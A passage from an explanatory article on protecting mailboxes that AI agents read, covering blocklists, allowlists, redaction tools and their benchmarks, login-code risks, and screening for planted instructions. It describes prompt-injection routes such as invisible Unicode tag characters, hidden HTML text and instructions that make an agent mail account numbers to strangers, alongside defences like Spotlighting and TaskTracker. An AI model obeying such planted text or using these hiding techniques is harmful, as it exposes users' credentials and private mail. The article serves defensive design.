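The pottery studio's reset link is the most worrying miss, because no list can cover every phrase a small company might use. An attacker who controls the agent can also choose which service to request a reset from. A filter that recognises reset emails from 95% of services therefore gives less than 95% protection, because the attacker needs only one valuable account among the other 5%. A code or link that passes the blocklist will probably reach the agent intact, because AgentCloak's listed redaction types do not include login codes.

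False alarms are less dangerous but harder to notice, because a wrongly withheld email such as "Dress code for Friday" never appears in the agent's answers. The test produces this false alarm because it uses the Nylas pattern more broadly than Nylas intended. Nylas applies the pattern only to mail from the service the agent is signing up for, where a loose match does no harm.

### Allowlists and the Apache rule

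An allowlist withholds everything the user has not approved. gmail-proxy, a small MCP server on GitHub, lets an agent read only mail with one Gmail label that the user chooses, such as "HOUSE" for correspondence about a house. The server includes the label in each search and checks it again before returning a message. The agent can open an attachment only if its email has the label.

If the user has labelled only mail about the marketing plan, gmail-proxy withholds all seven sensitive messages in the test, including the pottery studio's reset link. It also withholds the colleague's email about the dress code. It withholds every unlabelled message, whatever the sender or subject, so an email with a stranger's planted instructions can reach the agent only if something applies the label to it.

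An allowlist based on labels requires someone to label the messages. A user can automate this with a Gmail rule, but any mistake in the rule carries over to the allowlist. The agent also cannot find anything the user forgot to label, so it cannot reliably answer a general question such as "did anyone write to me about this?". AgentMail, a company that provides inboxes for agents, recommends an allowlist of senders for personal agents and suggests blocklists mainly for spam. An allowlist suits an agent with one job, such as handling a house purchase, better than it suits a general assistant.

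The Apache Software Foundation supports open-source software projects, which discuss most of their work on public mailing lists but also have private ones. The private lists contain debates about who should become a member, legal correspondence and reports of misconduct. Apache's *PonyMail MCP Server* documents a server that lets agents search the archives but blocks every private list unless the user has specifically allowed it. Apache considers giving these messages to a language model "materially different from a human reading the same archive", especially when an outside company runs the model and may store the text. The block is an interim measure until the foundation's rules on mailing lists cover language models.

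Apache's server first refuses to fetch lists whose names match known patterns, such as `private@`, `security@` and `board@apache.org`. It then checks what the archive returns and blocks anything flagged as private, which catches private lists with unusual names. A bulk download is raw text with no flag, so the server looks up the list's status first. A user who sets new name patterns loses the defaults, but the flag check still applies.

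An authorised user can exempt a list from both checks. Apache expects the first users of this exemption to be developers handling vulnerability reports on their own project's `security@` list, where the content is mostly technical. AgentCloak treats `security@` as a sign of account alerts, so its rule would remove mail that a developer needs for work if they exchange vulnerability reports with another company's `security@` address.

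Apache can do this reliably because its archive already records which lists are private, but an ordinary mailbox has no such record. Some companies add confidentiality labels to their mail, but a label helps only if the software enforces it, and Microsoft's Copilot has failed to do so.

### Can a model recognise sensitive mail?

A classifier that reads the body could, in principle, recognise the pottery studio's link or the German statement without a rule for either, but the evidence so far suggests it would also withhold a lot of harmless mail.

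Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, tested six classifiers on 16,000 American diplomatic cables, which officials had classified when they wrote them. BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text, was the most accurate. It found 86.66% of the sensitive cables, and 92.21% of the cables it flagged were sensitive.

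A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 99% on the original cables, but many of them contained phrases stating that the cable was secret, and the classifier had learned to spot those phrases. Its accuracy fell to 86.26% once the researchers removed them. Testing a mail filter on messages headed "Confidential" is likely to overstate its accuracy in the same way.

Just over half of the cables were sensitive, a far higher share than in most mailboxes. BERT's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless cables. With the same error rates, in the earlier example of a mailbox with 2,000 messages, 20 of them sensitive, BERT would catch about 17 of the 20 and withhold about 160 harmless messages. About nine in ten of the withheld messages would therefore be harmless.

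Personal email may be even harder to identify. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2026) uses email from the energy company Enron, and counts a message as sensitive if earlier annotators had marked it as purely personal, or as personal but in a professional context. One classifier tested had a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.47, so it missed almost half of the sensitive emails, and more than half of the emails it flagged were not sensitive. Part of the difficulty is that "personal" is a matter of judgement and includes many harmless messages. Login codes and reset links are much easier to define, and a classifier trained only to find those would probably do better.

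A classifier can itself expose private mail, depending on where it runs. unblocklabs' *Gmail Intake Firewall*, a plugin for the agent software OpenClaw, has a language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.5, classify each email before any agent sees it. The plugin quarantines an email if the model finds it risky or uncertain, or if the classifier fails. It mainly looks for hostile mail, such as phishing and planted instructions, although a user can also set it so that personal mail never wakes an agent. The check sends the text of every email to OpenAI. This is reasonable protection against attackers, but a user may have installed a filter to keep private mail away from model providers.

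A classifier on the user's own computer would avoid this, and it could be small. In tests by Zainab and colleagues, a simple word-frequency classifier found 86.41% of the sensitive cables, almost as many as BERT, with a fraction of the computation. Such a classifier could run after the blocklist and catch some of what the fixed rules miss, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Release after approval

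False alarms matter less if the user can release a withheld message. Material Security, an email security company, sells businesses software that searches mailboxes for password resets, login links, and messages with financial data, personal details or legal documents, and hides their contents. To read one, the user must confirm their identity through an approved app. The software protects the message in the mailbox itself, so it works however an agent reaches the mail, whereas AgentCloak filters only for agents that connect through it. But if an unlocked message stays readable, an agent that searches the mailbox later can read it too.

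Users will tolerate only so many approval requests. MultiMail's *When Did You Last Read Your Agent's Sent Folder?* describes a mode in which the user must approve every incoming and outgoing email. This is thorough, but the user still has to handle every message, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. MultiMail's default holds only outgoing mail. Asking the user only when the agent needs a blocked message to answer a question would lead to far fewer prompts.

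Who releases a quarantined message also matters. In the plugin from unblocklabs, an agent can list the quarantined items, show the user the sender, subject and reasons for suspicion but not the body, and ask what to do. The agent then calls the release tool itself, so the safeguard depends on the agent reporting the user's answer correctly. MultiMail handles a similar problem better, because an agent can request more freedom but the change takes effect only when the user approves it with a one-time code. That works as long as the code doesn't go to a mailbox the agent can read.

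### Attachments

Filters that work on text struggle with attachments. A scanned passport contains no characters for a pattern to match, and a PDF needs separate software to extract its text. ryanfren gives this as the reason why AgentCloak has no tool for opening attachments. AgentCloak also hides file details by default, though users can choose to show them. Even these details can be sensitive, since a file name like "Termination agreement.pdf" reveals a good deal.

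The agent can't read an invoice or a contract sent as an attachment, and under the default settings it can't even report that the message has one. ryanfren says this is probably the project's biggest gap and suggests a future tool that would extract attachments' text and run it through the same filters.

Kindo's gateway connects AI agents to business tools. Kindo's *MCP API data loss prevention* describes a feature customers can turn on that redacts text and blocks any result containing audio, an embedded binary file or a type of content the gateway doesn't recognise. The gateway blocks the entire result, including any readable text in it. If the inspection system is down, the call fails rather than returning unfiltered data.

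The exception is images, which Kindo returns unchanged because its engine does not read text in them. A screenshot of a bank statement reaches the agent whole, and a model that can interpret images will read it as easily as an email. Kindo would be safer if it treated images as it treats audio.

### What a search can reveal about blocked mail

An agent can learn that a message exists even when the filter withholds its contents. If the user asks about a particular clinic, and AgentCloak returns no messages but reports that it withheld three, the agent can infer that the mailbox contains three messages about the clinic.

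Search tools could reveal information about hidden documents long before AI agents existed. HCL Software's *Domain Search security* warns administrators of its office software that users may be able to work out confidential information merely from the existence of a search result. ServiceNow's *Content security in AI Search* notes that security rules can remove results after the software has counted them, so the count may be higher than the number of results on the page. Hurley (2009), in *Preventing Information Leakage in the Search Engine*, found that even the order of the permitted results can carry information about hidden documents, because search engines usually rank results with statistics from the whole collection, including documents the user may not see.

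This happens in each case because the software searches everything and filters afterwards. AgentCloak works this way too. An agent that can run unlimited searches can learn more from a series of counts than from a single count.

AgentCloak lets the user turn off the count of withheld messages, which reduces the leak but can mislead the user. Without the count, an agent that finds nothing from the bank will tell the user that the bank hasn't written, and the user may believe it because nothing shows that there is a message to look for. Turning the count off may not close the leak completely either. If the agent requests 50 messages and receives 47, although more pages of results follow, it can guess that the other three were withheld.

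Searching only the permitted mail is a better solution. Hurley built a search engine that gives each user an index of only the documents they may see. gmail-proxy comes close with much less effort by adding the label to the query, so Gmail never matches the other messages. This is easy with an allowlist but difficult with a blocklist, because a mail provider's search syntax cannot express every blocking rule.

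These leaks are minor for a private user whose own agent runs the searches. Knowing that a bank has written rarely helps a thief much, and a password reset link that the filter misses is a far greater risk. The leaks matter more when the existence of a message is secret, as with mail from a clinic or a divorce lawyer.

### Agents that need login codes

Some companies want agents to read the codes that AgentCloak blocks. Barraclough, who writes for Nylas, argues that an agent without access to email cannot sign up for services, complete two-factor logins or recover an account. AgentMail describes how an agent with its own inbox starts a signup, receives the verification email, extracts the code and finishes creating the account. In November 2026 another company, MachineMail, launched inboxes that let agents sign up for services and receive codes, according to *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*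 (Neely, 2026). MachineMail scores each incoming message for hostile intent before the agent reads it.

PolicyLayer sells software that controls what agents may do with MCP tools. Its page *extract_codes* gives a low risk rating to a tool that pulls codes and verification links out of an agent's latest email, because the tool is read-only. The page notes that uncontrolled reading can leak sensitive information, but describes such tools as safe to allow by default. PolicyLayer's suggested policy for Gmail likewise limits how often an agent can send mail or change labels, but lets it search and read freely.

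Rating a tool by whether it changes anything doesn't work for login codes. Reading a code changes nothing in the mailbox, but whoever has it can change a great deal in the account it opens, as the Comet demonstration showed. Nylas and Barraclough both want agents to use codes, but they are clearer about this than PolicyLayer. Nylas tells developers never to log codes because "OTPs are credentials", and Barraclough calls the inbox "a credential store".

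The rating is easier to defend for the tool it describes, though, because that tool belongs to an email server on which the agent creates a new inbox for a signup. The codes sent there open accounts the agent just created, so a thief who steals one gains little. In a mailbox someone has used for fifteen years, the codes open that person's bank, tax and medical accounts. Most of the disagreement disappears if an agent that needs codes has its own inbox and can't access codes in its user's mailbox.

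A separate inbox still carries risks, because strangers can write to it and some of the new accounts may later hold money or data. Nylas advises developers to sign agents up only for services they have permission to use, respect terms that forbid automated registration, limit how much mail the inbox can send, and read each code once without storing it.

Some users will still want an agent to log in to one of their existing accounts with a code sent to their mailbox. Android has a narrow exception for codes sent by text message. Android Developers directs apps that need a code to special interfaces, one of which asks the user's permission to read a single message. A mail filter could similarly release one message from a sender the user has just named, with the permission expiring after ten minutes. AgentCloak only has a switch for the whole security category, so letting one code through also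 exposes every reset link and login alert. Until filters offer finer control, it is safer for the user to open the email and paste the code into the conversation.

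## Redacting details inside the messages that pass

The blocklist lets most mail through, and some of it contains details the agent doesn't need, such as a card number in a client's reply or an access key in a colleague's note. To redact these details, the software has to find each one and replace it. AgentCloak finds them only by matching patterns, and ryanfren warns that it may miss some formats. Other tools also use checksums, nearby words, randomness tests or machine learning.

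### Patterns, checksums and context words

A regular expression describes a pattern of characters. For example, `\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}` matches three digits, two digits and four digits joined by hyphens, which is how Americans usually write a Social Security number. Such a rule runs in a fraction of a millisecond and gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can read it to see why it masked a string. But it checks only the pattern, so it misses a Social Security number written without hyphens and masks a part number that has the same format.

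The order of the patterns matters too. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that hides personal details in questions to a chatbot. The program looks for nine-digit bank routing numbers before five-digit ZIP codes, because otherwise the ZIP rule could mask part of a routing number and leave the other digits visible.

Card numbers have a built-in test. The last digit is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others so that software can catch typing errors. The calculation, known as the Luhn check, has three steps:

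1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

In a sixteen-digit number, this means doubling the first and third digits of each group of four. The standard test number 4012 8888 8888 1881 passes:

| Group | After doubling and subtracting | Sum |
|---|---|---|
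| 4012 | 8, 0, 2, 2 | 12 |
| 8888 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 30 |
| 8888 | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 30 |
| 1881 | 2, 8, 7, 1 | 18 |
| Total | | 90 |

The Luhn check computes a total from a card number's digits and passes the number only if that total is a multiple of 10. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes, so one random number in ten does too. If a mailbox contains 300 sixteen-digit order and tracking numbers with random digits, a pattern alone masks all 300, and a pattern with a Luhn check masks about 30. The checksum for US bank routing numbers uses different weights but also passes about one random number in ten. However, a card number with one mistyped digit fails the Luhn check, so the filter leaves it unmasked and the agent receives the other fifteen digits correctly.

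Dates have no checksum, and most dates in a mailbox are harmless, so a rule can instead require a keyword nearby, such as "DOB" before a date of birth. Jathanna's rule for driver's licences works only if a phrase such as "driver's license" appears within 60 characters, and it masks only the number. He compared his program, SurrogateShield, with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source redaction tool, whose date rule flags dates of every kind. Both found every birth date in the test, but only 51% of the dates Presidio flagged were birth dates, compared with 99% for SurrogateShield. Real mail can also reveal a birth date without any of the usual keywords, as in "Mum turns 70 on 4 March".

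### Random strings and API keys

Some API keys have a recognisable beginning, while others look like random characters. According to ryanfren, AgentCloak masks keys that start with `sk_` or `pk_`, Amazon Web Services keys, bearer tokens (strings that give access to whoever presents them) and private encryption keys in PEM format.

Software can measure how random a string looks by calculating its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string. A string of one repeated character has an entropy of 0 bits, and a string of 32 different characters has 5 bits. One redaction library for the Go programming language, documented on pkg.go.dev, masks letter-and-digit strings with an entropy above 4.5. It also masks anything that matches one of more than 180 known key formats.

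If that threshold is in bits per character, the usual unit, a string needs at least 23 different characters to reach it, because k different characters give at most log₂ k bits. A twelve-character password can't reach it, and neither can a hexadecimal key of any length, because hexadecimal has only sixteen symbols and so gives at most 4 bits per character. The entropy test and the format rules would both miss "The wifi password is bluebell7".

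The test also flags harmless strings. According to the library's documentation, applying it to raw text would corrupt random-looking identifiers. The library avoids this in structured data by skipping the fields that hold identifiers, but an email body has no such fields, and commercial mail is full of links containing long random strings. Masking a tracking link does no harm, but masking the link to a shared document can make the message useless.

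### Models that find names

Names have no fixed format, so finding them takes a named-entity recognition model, which is trained on text in which people have marked the names. The model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place or organisation, or as none of these. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can recognise a name that was not in its training data. Presidio combines patterns with models from spaCy, a widely used software package.

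Jathanna measured how much each method adds to F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). (The filter in the first section's example, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 72%, has an F1 of 80%.) Patterns with checksums and context words reached an F1 of 65.11%. Adding spaCy raised it by 31.5 points, mostly by detecting names of people, places and organisations. A second small model, which rechecked spaCy's uncertain cases, added 0.78 points.

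These models make mistakes that a person wouldn't. spaCy can label the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so developers usually keep a list of words that the software must leave alone. Place names are harder, because "Wyoming" is harmless in a question about the state's tax benefits but personal in "Revanth lives in Wyoming". Jathanna's program leaves a place name visible only if every mention of it is in a phrase such as "what is" or "tell me about".

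Software can redact names it already has without a model. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026), supplying the names of patients and caregivers raised one detector's recall by 5.19 percentage points and that of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, by 4.06. It hardly changed the recall of a third detector, a version of the GLiNER model. This method suits email because message headers usually name the sender and recipients. Finding the names of people mentioned only in the body would still require a model.

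In the same tests, the GLiNER detector's recall varied with the text. It found 97.8% of the sensitive characters in one set of invented English medical texts, 96.3% in another and 90.3% in a third. In the second set it also masked 11.5% of the harmless characters, or 4.3% if masking a person's age doesn't count as an error.

A general language model can also detect details if a prompt asks it to list them, including those with no fixed form, such as an illness or a religion. But unless the model runs on the user's own computer, its provider receives the unredacted mail, as with the classifiers that sort whole messages. Jathanna puts the delay for a local language model on ordinary hardware at one to ten seconds per query, compared with an average of 26 milliseconds for his own program. At that rate, the local model would take between 20 seconds and more than three minutes to check twenty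 messages one after another.

### Placeholders and substitutes

AgentCloak replaces most details with the same word, `[REDACTED]`, so the agent can't tell a card number from an access key or see whether two masked values are the same. A label that gives the type helps with the first problem. For example, the software in Grafana's *pii and secrets redaction* writes `[REDACTED:bearer-token]`.

Numbered placeholders help with the second problem. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives each distinct value its own label, so a person's full name becomes `[PERSON_1]` wherever it appears and a model can follow who did what. However, the software compares whole strings, so "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes `[PERSON_1]` and "Andre" becomes `[PERSON_2]`. A model could easily conclude that these are two people.

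Jathanna's program uses realistic substitutes instead of placeholders. "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise", and an invented card number passes the Luhn check. He used BERTScore, which compares texts by their meaning as a language model represents it, to measure how similar each altered question was to the original. Substitutes scored 94.85% and Presidio's placeholders 81.59%. The higher score doesn't show that a model gives better answers, because a sentence with an invented name will naturally resemble a sentence with a real one.

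Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, to recover the hidden values from 100 altered questions. It recovered 3 of 196 values behind placeholders and none of 196 behind substitutes. The true rate for substitutes could still be about 1.5%, the same as the rate for placeholders, so the test doesn't establish a difference.

If the software keeps a private table of placeholders and originals, it can restore the real values in the model's answer. Jathanna's program stores the table in encrypted form on the user's device and works through the answer in three passes:

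1. It replaces exact matches, longest first.
2. For substitutes it has not yet found, it looks for parts of them, such as a first name alone.
3. It looks for near matches to any that remain.

The second pass skips substitutes that the first has already restored, because otherwise the program might restore "Ashley Wise" and then also replace the first word of "Ashley County". The program keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the model. If it sent the restored copy back with the next question, the model's provider would receive everything the program had hidden in the first question.

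Restoring values is riskier in email than in a chat. A reader will notice `[PERSON_1]` left in a draft, but probably not a leftover fake name such as "Ashley Wise". Restoring values in outgoing mail can also undo the redaction. If a planted instruction made the agent write `[ACCOUNT_1]` to a stranger, the software would fill in the real number. This can't happen with AgentCloak's `[REDACTED]`, because nothing links the word to a particular value.

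### Email addresses and large sums in AgentCloak

AgentCloak removes email addresses from the sender, recipient and participant fields, leaving only the display names. It replaces addresses in the message body with `[EMAIL_REDACTED]`. This is meant to stop an agent from passing the user's contacts to outside systems. The agent can still draft a reply, because AgentCloak fills in the recipients itself.

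The disadvantage is that senders choose their own display names, so a stranger who sets theirs to "Ariel" looks to the agent exactly like Ariel. People often spot a phishing email because the address doesn't match the name, and an agent behind AgentCloak can't make that comparison. Showing only the part after the @ would partly restore this ability, though with a small company it would also reveal where the person works. An agent that guesses a masked address can also probably confirm it by searching for mail from it, because AgentCloak accepts searches in Gmail's syntax.

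By default, AgentCloak also masks large dollar amounts, which ryanfren describes by the format `$X,XXX.XX`. It would hide $1,200.00 on an invoice but leave $950.00 visible. Amounts in euros, or written as "12.5k", don't fit the format. An agent asked for the month's total expenses sees only the small amounts and may give a total that is far too low. Leaking an amount can be embarrassing, but a thief can't use it to take money, as they could with a card number. People who want help with invoices can reasonably turn this setting off and leave the rest of the redaction on.

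### Why the benchmarks disagree

Published results for redaction tools range from perfect to very poor, sometimes for the same tool. In November 2026, Yashwant and colleagues at the recruitment company ManpowerGroup compared four redaction designs on 100 invented resumes for warehouse jobs. Each resume had nine details to hide, such as the applicant's name, address and date of birth, and six terms to keep, such as skills and employers. All four designs received the applicant's name in advance and searched for it directly.

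| Design | Median time per resume | Details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 0.20 ms | 88.9% |
| Presidio with added patterns | 37.59 ms | 100% |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 30.23 ms | 100% |
| spaCy for names, patterns for the rest | 13.48 ms | 100% |

None of the designs masked a term it should have kept. The extra time is trivial next to the median language model call in the comparison workload, which took about nine seconds. Yashwant and colleagues therefore recommend the last design and suggest keeping patterns as a fallback in case the model fails to load.

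In *REDACT*, published in June 2026, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues reported much lower scores. They created 13,427 records with 51 types of personal detail in 25 languages and tested five detectors on 1,000 of them, 40 per language. They also measured recall separately for the most sensitive details, including religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive details |
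|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Part of the gap comes from what each test covers. Yashwant and colleagues scored a handful of types and wrote patterns for those that Presidio lacks. The REDACT records contain many types that Presidio has no rule for, and each of these counts as a miss. To account for this problem, *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction in scanned documents, also reports a separate score for the types a tool supports. Language also matters, because only 40 of the 1,000 REDACT records were in English, while all the resumes were.

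The resumes also spell every detail out, but the REDACT records include initials, the last four digits of an identity number and text already masked as "[NAME]". Presidio found 23% of the details written in full, 2% of the partial ones and 7% of the disguised ones. Some of these misses don't matter, since an already masked name reveals nothing.

The two teams also scored the results differently. Yashwant and colleagues counted a leak only if the value was still readable after redaction. Vats and colleagues required the detector to give the right type, so a detector that masked a phone number as an account number got no credit, even though the number was hidden. They also counted each full name in their records as three details (the full name, the first name and the family name).

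The score of 0.195 therefore overstates how much an English speaker's mail would leak through Presidio, and the score of 100% is weak evidence of performance on real mail. The resumes all had the same layout, and Yashwant and colleagues had adjusted the rules to suit them. The references in the 100 resumes shared only five names, so finding every reference meant recognising five people. The researchers expect misses on messier text.

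Jathanna's test of Presidio gave a result in between, with a recall of 92.91% and an F1 of 89.05% on eleven types of detail in English questions to a chatbot. His own program reached an F1 of 98.87% on all 22 types it covers. But he chose some of its settings using the same questions, which Claude Sonnet had written for the test, and he acknowledges that this may have inflated the score.

### Results on email

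In the test closest to an ordinary mailbox, *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) used 175,000 German emails to train and test three models that find 14 types of personal detail. It used 60% of the messages for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and repeated this five times with different splits. The best model had a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 93.7%, for an F1 of 0.94. The smallest model had an F1 of 0.92.

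These are good results on informal text, but the models were trained on thousands of similar emails in which the details were already marked, and few users could supply such a collection from their own mail. Saha and colleagues also found worse results on a small set of medical texts, where they think the shortage of marked examples matters more than the choice of model.

An agent can call Redakto through an MCP server to redact a document before passing it on. This doesn't hide the text from the agent, which must already have it to send it to the tool. To keep details from the agent, the same software would have to process the mail server's results before the agent receives them.

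Deciding which details to hide can be harder than finding them. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 documents marked up by hand to separate details that should always be hidden from those that depend on the situation. Its score is the number of mandatory details a model hides, divided by the total number of mandatory details plus penalties for masking too much. A model that hides eight of ten mandatory details and also masks part of two harmless passages scores 8/(10 + 2), or 0.67.

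Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 35 models tested, at 0.71 overall. On the 16 emails in the collection it scored 0.77, GPT-5.4 scored 0.74, the OpenAI Privacy Filter 0.64 and Nvidia's version of GLiNER 0.56. All 16 emails were invented, including a password reset, a bank alert and a message containing company logins. AgentCloak's blocklist would probably withhold several of the 16 before redaction began.

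Brynjólfsson and colleagues also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the details that should always be hidden and left 94.1% of the harmless text alone. They masked only 47.7% of the details that depend on the situation, with some people masking nearly all of them and others hardly any. A default setting will therefore hide too much for some users and too little for others, and a score on this kind of detail partly measures whether a model shares the researchers' judgement.

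### The chance that at least one detail leaks

A filter with a recall of 95% is still likely to miss at least one sensitive detail in a message that contains many, and one leaked account number may be enough to cause harm. If the filter catches each detail with probability r, independently of the others, it catches all n details with probability rⁿ. The chance that at least one leaks is therefore 1 − rⁿ. With a recall of 95% and 20 details, it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

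| Recall | 5 details | 20 details | 100 details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.7% (best model on German email) | 28% | 73% | over 99% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

A filter would need a recall of about 99.74% to keep the chance of a leak below 5% for a message with 20 details. No detector came close to that recall on the German emails.

Most messages contain far fewer than 20 details. Brynjólfsson and colleagues decided against using the Enron emails, partly because the messages are short and seldom contain sensitive content. The risk is concentrated in a few messages, such as forms, applications and long threads. But an agent that reads hundreds of messages over a month encounters many details in total, so the right-hand column may describe a month's use better than it describes a single email.

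The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they usually are not. In the resume test, the pattern-only design caught eight of the nine details in each resume. If the misses were independent, each resume would have a 65% chance of a leak, so about 35 of the 100 resumes should have had no leaks. Instead, the patterns caught every phone number, address and birth date but missed the reference's name in all 100 resumes, because no pattern matches a name.

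If the design's 100 misses had fallen nine to a resume, only 12 resumes would have leaked anything, at the same recall. A recall of 88.9% is therefore compatible with leaks in 12% to 100% of documents. Recall and the number of details per document determine only the average number of leaks. With a recall of 95% and 20 details per message, one detail per message leaks on average, however the misses are spread.

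For someone choosing a filter, the types of detail it misses matter more than its average recall. If a filter catches every card number but no names, the user knows what will get through and can decide whether that is acceptable, which isn't possible with a filter that misses one card number in twenty at random. AgentCloak masks numbers and keys but leaves names visible by design, so its users need to find out which formats it misses. The best way is probably to send themselves test messages with invented numbers in the formats their own bank and tax office use.

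Redaction has to catch every copy of a sensitive detail in an email thread. Each reply usually quotes the earlier messages, so a number the filter misses once may appear several times. If a client types an account number with spaces in one message and without them in the next, and the filter recognises only one format, the agent still gets the number.

### What redaction costs the task

An agent can't do its job if it needs a detail that the filter has hidden. In an example from Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026), a user asks a support agent for a customer's contact information. The agent returns placeholders instead of the email address and phone number, so the answer is useless even though the redaction worked as intended.

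Redaction does much less harm to tasks that depend on the general sense of a text. Saha and colleagues trained models to predict whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights from court documents that contained 86 private details on average. The best model scored 0.86 on the original text, 0.86 with typed placeholders, 0.85 with random characters and 0.84 with a plain "XXXX". Two other models lost at most three points. But the models only had to choose between two answers and never had to repeat a name or number.

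Redaction harms written answers more. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small language model answered prompts with and without redaction, and a judge model chose the better answer. The judge preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt 75% to 80% of the time. The paper calls this loss modest, but that is hard to tell from these figures, because a preference doesn't show how much better an answer is. The samples were small, with 20 to 50 prompts each, and the models were much weaker than those that run most mail agents. *RedacBench* (2026), which tests language models as redactors, found the same trade-off: methods that hid more information often made the text significantly less useful.

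How much redaction hinders a mail agent therefore depends on the request. Sorting the inbox, summarising a thread or finding unanswered messages rarely requires an account number. Paying an invoice or filling in a form requires the details that the filter hides. The agent can still prepare a payment and leave a gap for the user to fill in, but only if it can detect that something is missing. This is a good reason to replace the detail with a visible placeholder rather than delete it or invent a substitute.

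### Identifying people from what remains

Hiding names and numbers doesn't make a person anonymous. *AgentDoxx* (2026) repeats a long-established estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of the US population. Someone trying to identify a person from these facts still needs a second source that lists them next to names, such as a public register. Researchers have done this with film ratings, matching anonymous Netflix users to people who had posted ratings on the film site IMDb.

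Software can check for the riskiest combinations of details. Jathanna's program has a list of ten, and when one appears, it warns the user and replaces every detail in it. AgentCloak's published list of redacted types includes none of the three details in the 87% estimate, so the agent would receive all of them.

Fixed lists cover only the simplest cases. An email might read, "The head of our Lisbon office, who came back from maternity leave in March, has asked for a transfer." It contains no name, number or address, yet any colleague would know whom it describes. The resumes from the November comparison have the same problem. Even after flawless redaction, one still shows that the applicant is a warehouse associate in Memphis who has driven a forklift for a named company since 2021, and a former colleague could probably name the person.

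Language models make this kind of detective work easier. *RedacBench* cites research in which models accurately inferred people's jobs, health and relationships from text without explicit identifiers. *AgentDoxx* describes studies in which models linked anonymised records to real people. In one, the model began working out identities during ordinary analysis without being asked. An agent with web search can look up clues as it finds them, and an agent with a mailbox can combine clues from many messages. AgentCloak redacts each message by the same rules, whatever the agent has already read in the others.

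The agent's provider usually knows who owns the mailbox, and AgentCloak shows the agent every sender's name, so neither the user nor Ariel was anonymous. Redaction protects them by hiding card numbers, account numbers and keys, and context can't reveal a random key. The context left after redaction matters most for people whom others write about, such as a patient, a job applicant or an employee in a dispute. An employer shouldn't assume that masked mail about them is anonymous, and the GDPR still covers information about anyone who could reasonably be identified. Blocking the whole message protects these people better than redaction does.

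## Cleaning the text and screening it for planted instructions

Redaction hides details that the agent shouldn't learn, while AgentCloak's cleaning and screening steps guard against text that a stranger planted to control the agent. Cleaning is simple and mostly works. Screening is much harder because an email with a planted instruction can look like any other email.

### What cleaning removes

A mail program doesn't show everything a message contains. HTML can include comments and hidden passages, and Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes invisible characters. An agent that receives the raw text may read sentences the user would not see.

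AgentCloak strips three groups of characters, according to ryanfren. Zero-width characters take up no space, and one in the middle of a word can stop a pattern from matching it. Direction-changing characters make software display text in a different order from how it is stored, so a person and a model may read the same line differently. Tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic Latin alphabet and can spell out whole sentences that only software reads.

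Stripping invisible characters slightly damages legitimate mail. The Scottish flag emoji uses tag characters and turns into a plain black flag without them. Emoji that combine several people may split into separate emoji, and some Persian words may lose the invisible break between their parts. An agent that sorts or summarises mail will rarely need these details.

Converting HTML to plain text is less certain to remove hidden text. A simple converter deletes the formatting code and keeps all the text, including passages the formatting had hidden, while a careful one keeps only what a mail program would display. ryanfren's description doesn't specify which kind AgentCloak uses. A user can find out by sending themselves an HTML message with a harmless hidden sentence and asking the agent to repeat the whole message.

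Cleaning cannot remove a planted instruction written in visible text. Good cleaning ensures only that a user who opens the message can see any instruction the agent reads, and people who have an agent read their mail will often not open it.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

The simplest screening looks for known phrases, as AgentCloak does, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the instructions. Socket's *email-guard-mcp* describes a free tool that also works without a language model and checks outgoing mail for secrets. By default the tool calls an outside web service, so even a filter without AI may send the user's mail to another company's server. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists an email gateway whose developers publish a table of the techniques it misses and warn that "no detection is perfect".

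A classifier, such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each message a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to flag it.

A general language model can also check an email for planted instructions if prompted to. This is slower and more expensive, and the model has to read the attacker's text, which might influence it too.

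TaskTracker, a method from a group that includes Microsoft researchers, compares a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text) before and after the model reads the email. A small classifier then looks for the kind of change that occurs when a model takes up a different task. This model need not be the one that runs the agent, so a filter could use a small open model.

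Other methods try to stop the agent from obeying planted instructions rather than detect them. Google Cloud advises developers to put outside text between clear markers and tell the model never to treat anything between them as an instruction. Spotlighting, a stronger version, also changes the email text, for example by replacing every space with an unusual string, so the model can recognise all of it as outside material.

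### A contest with attackers who knew the defences

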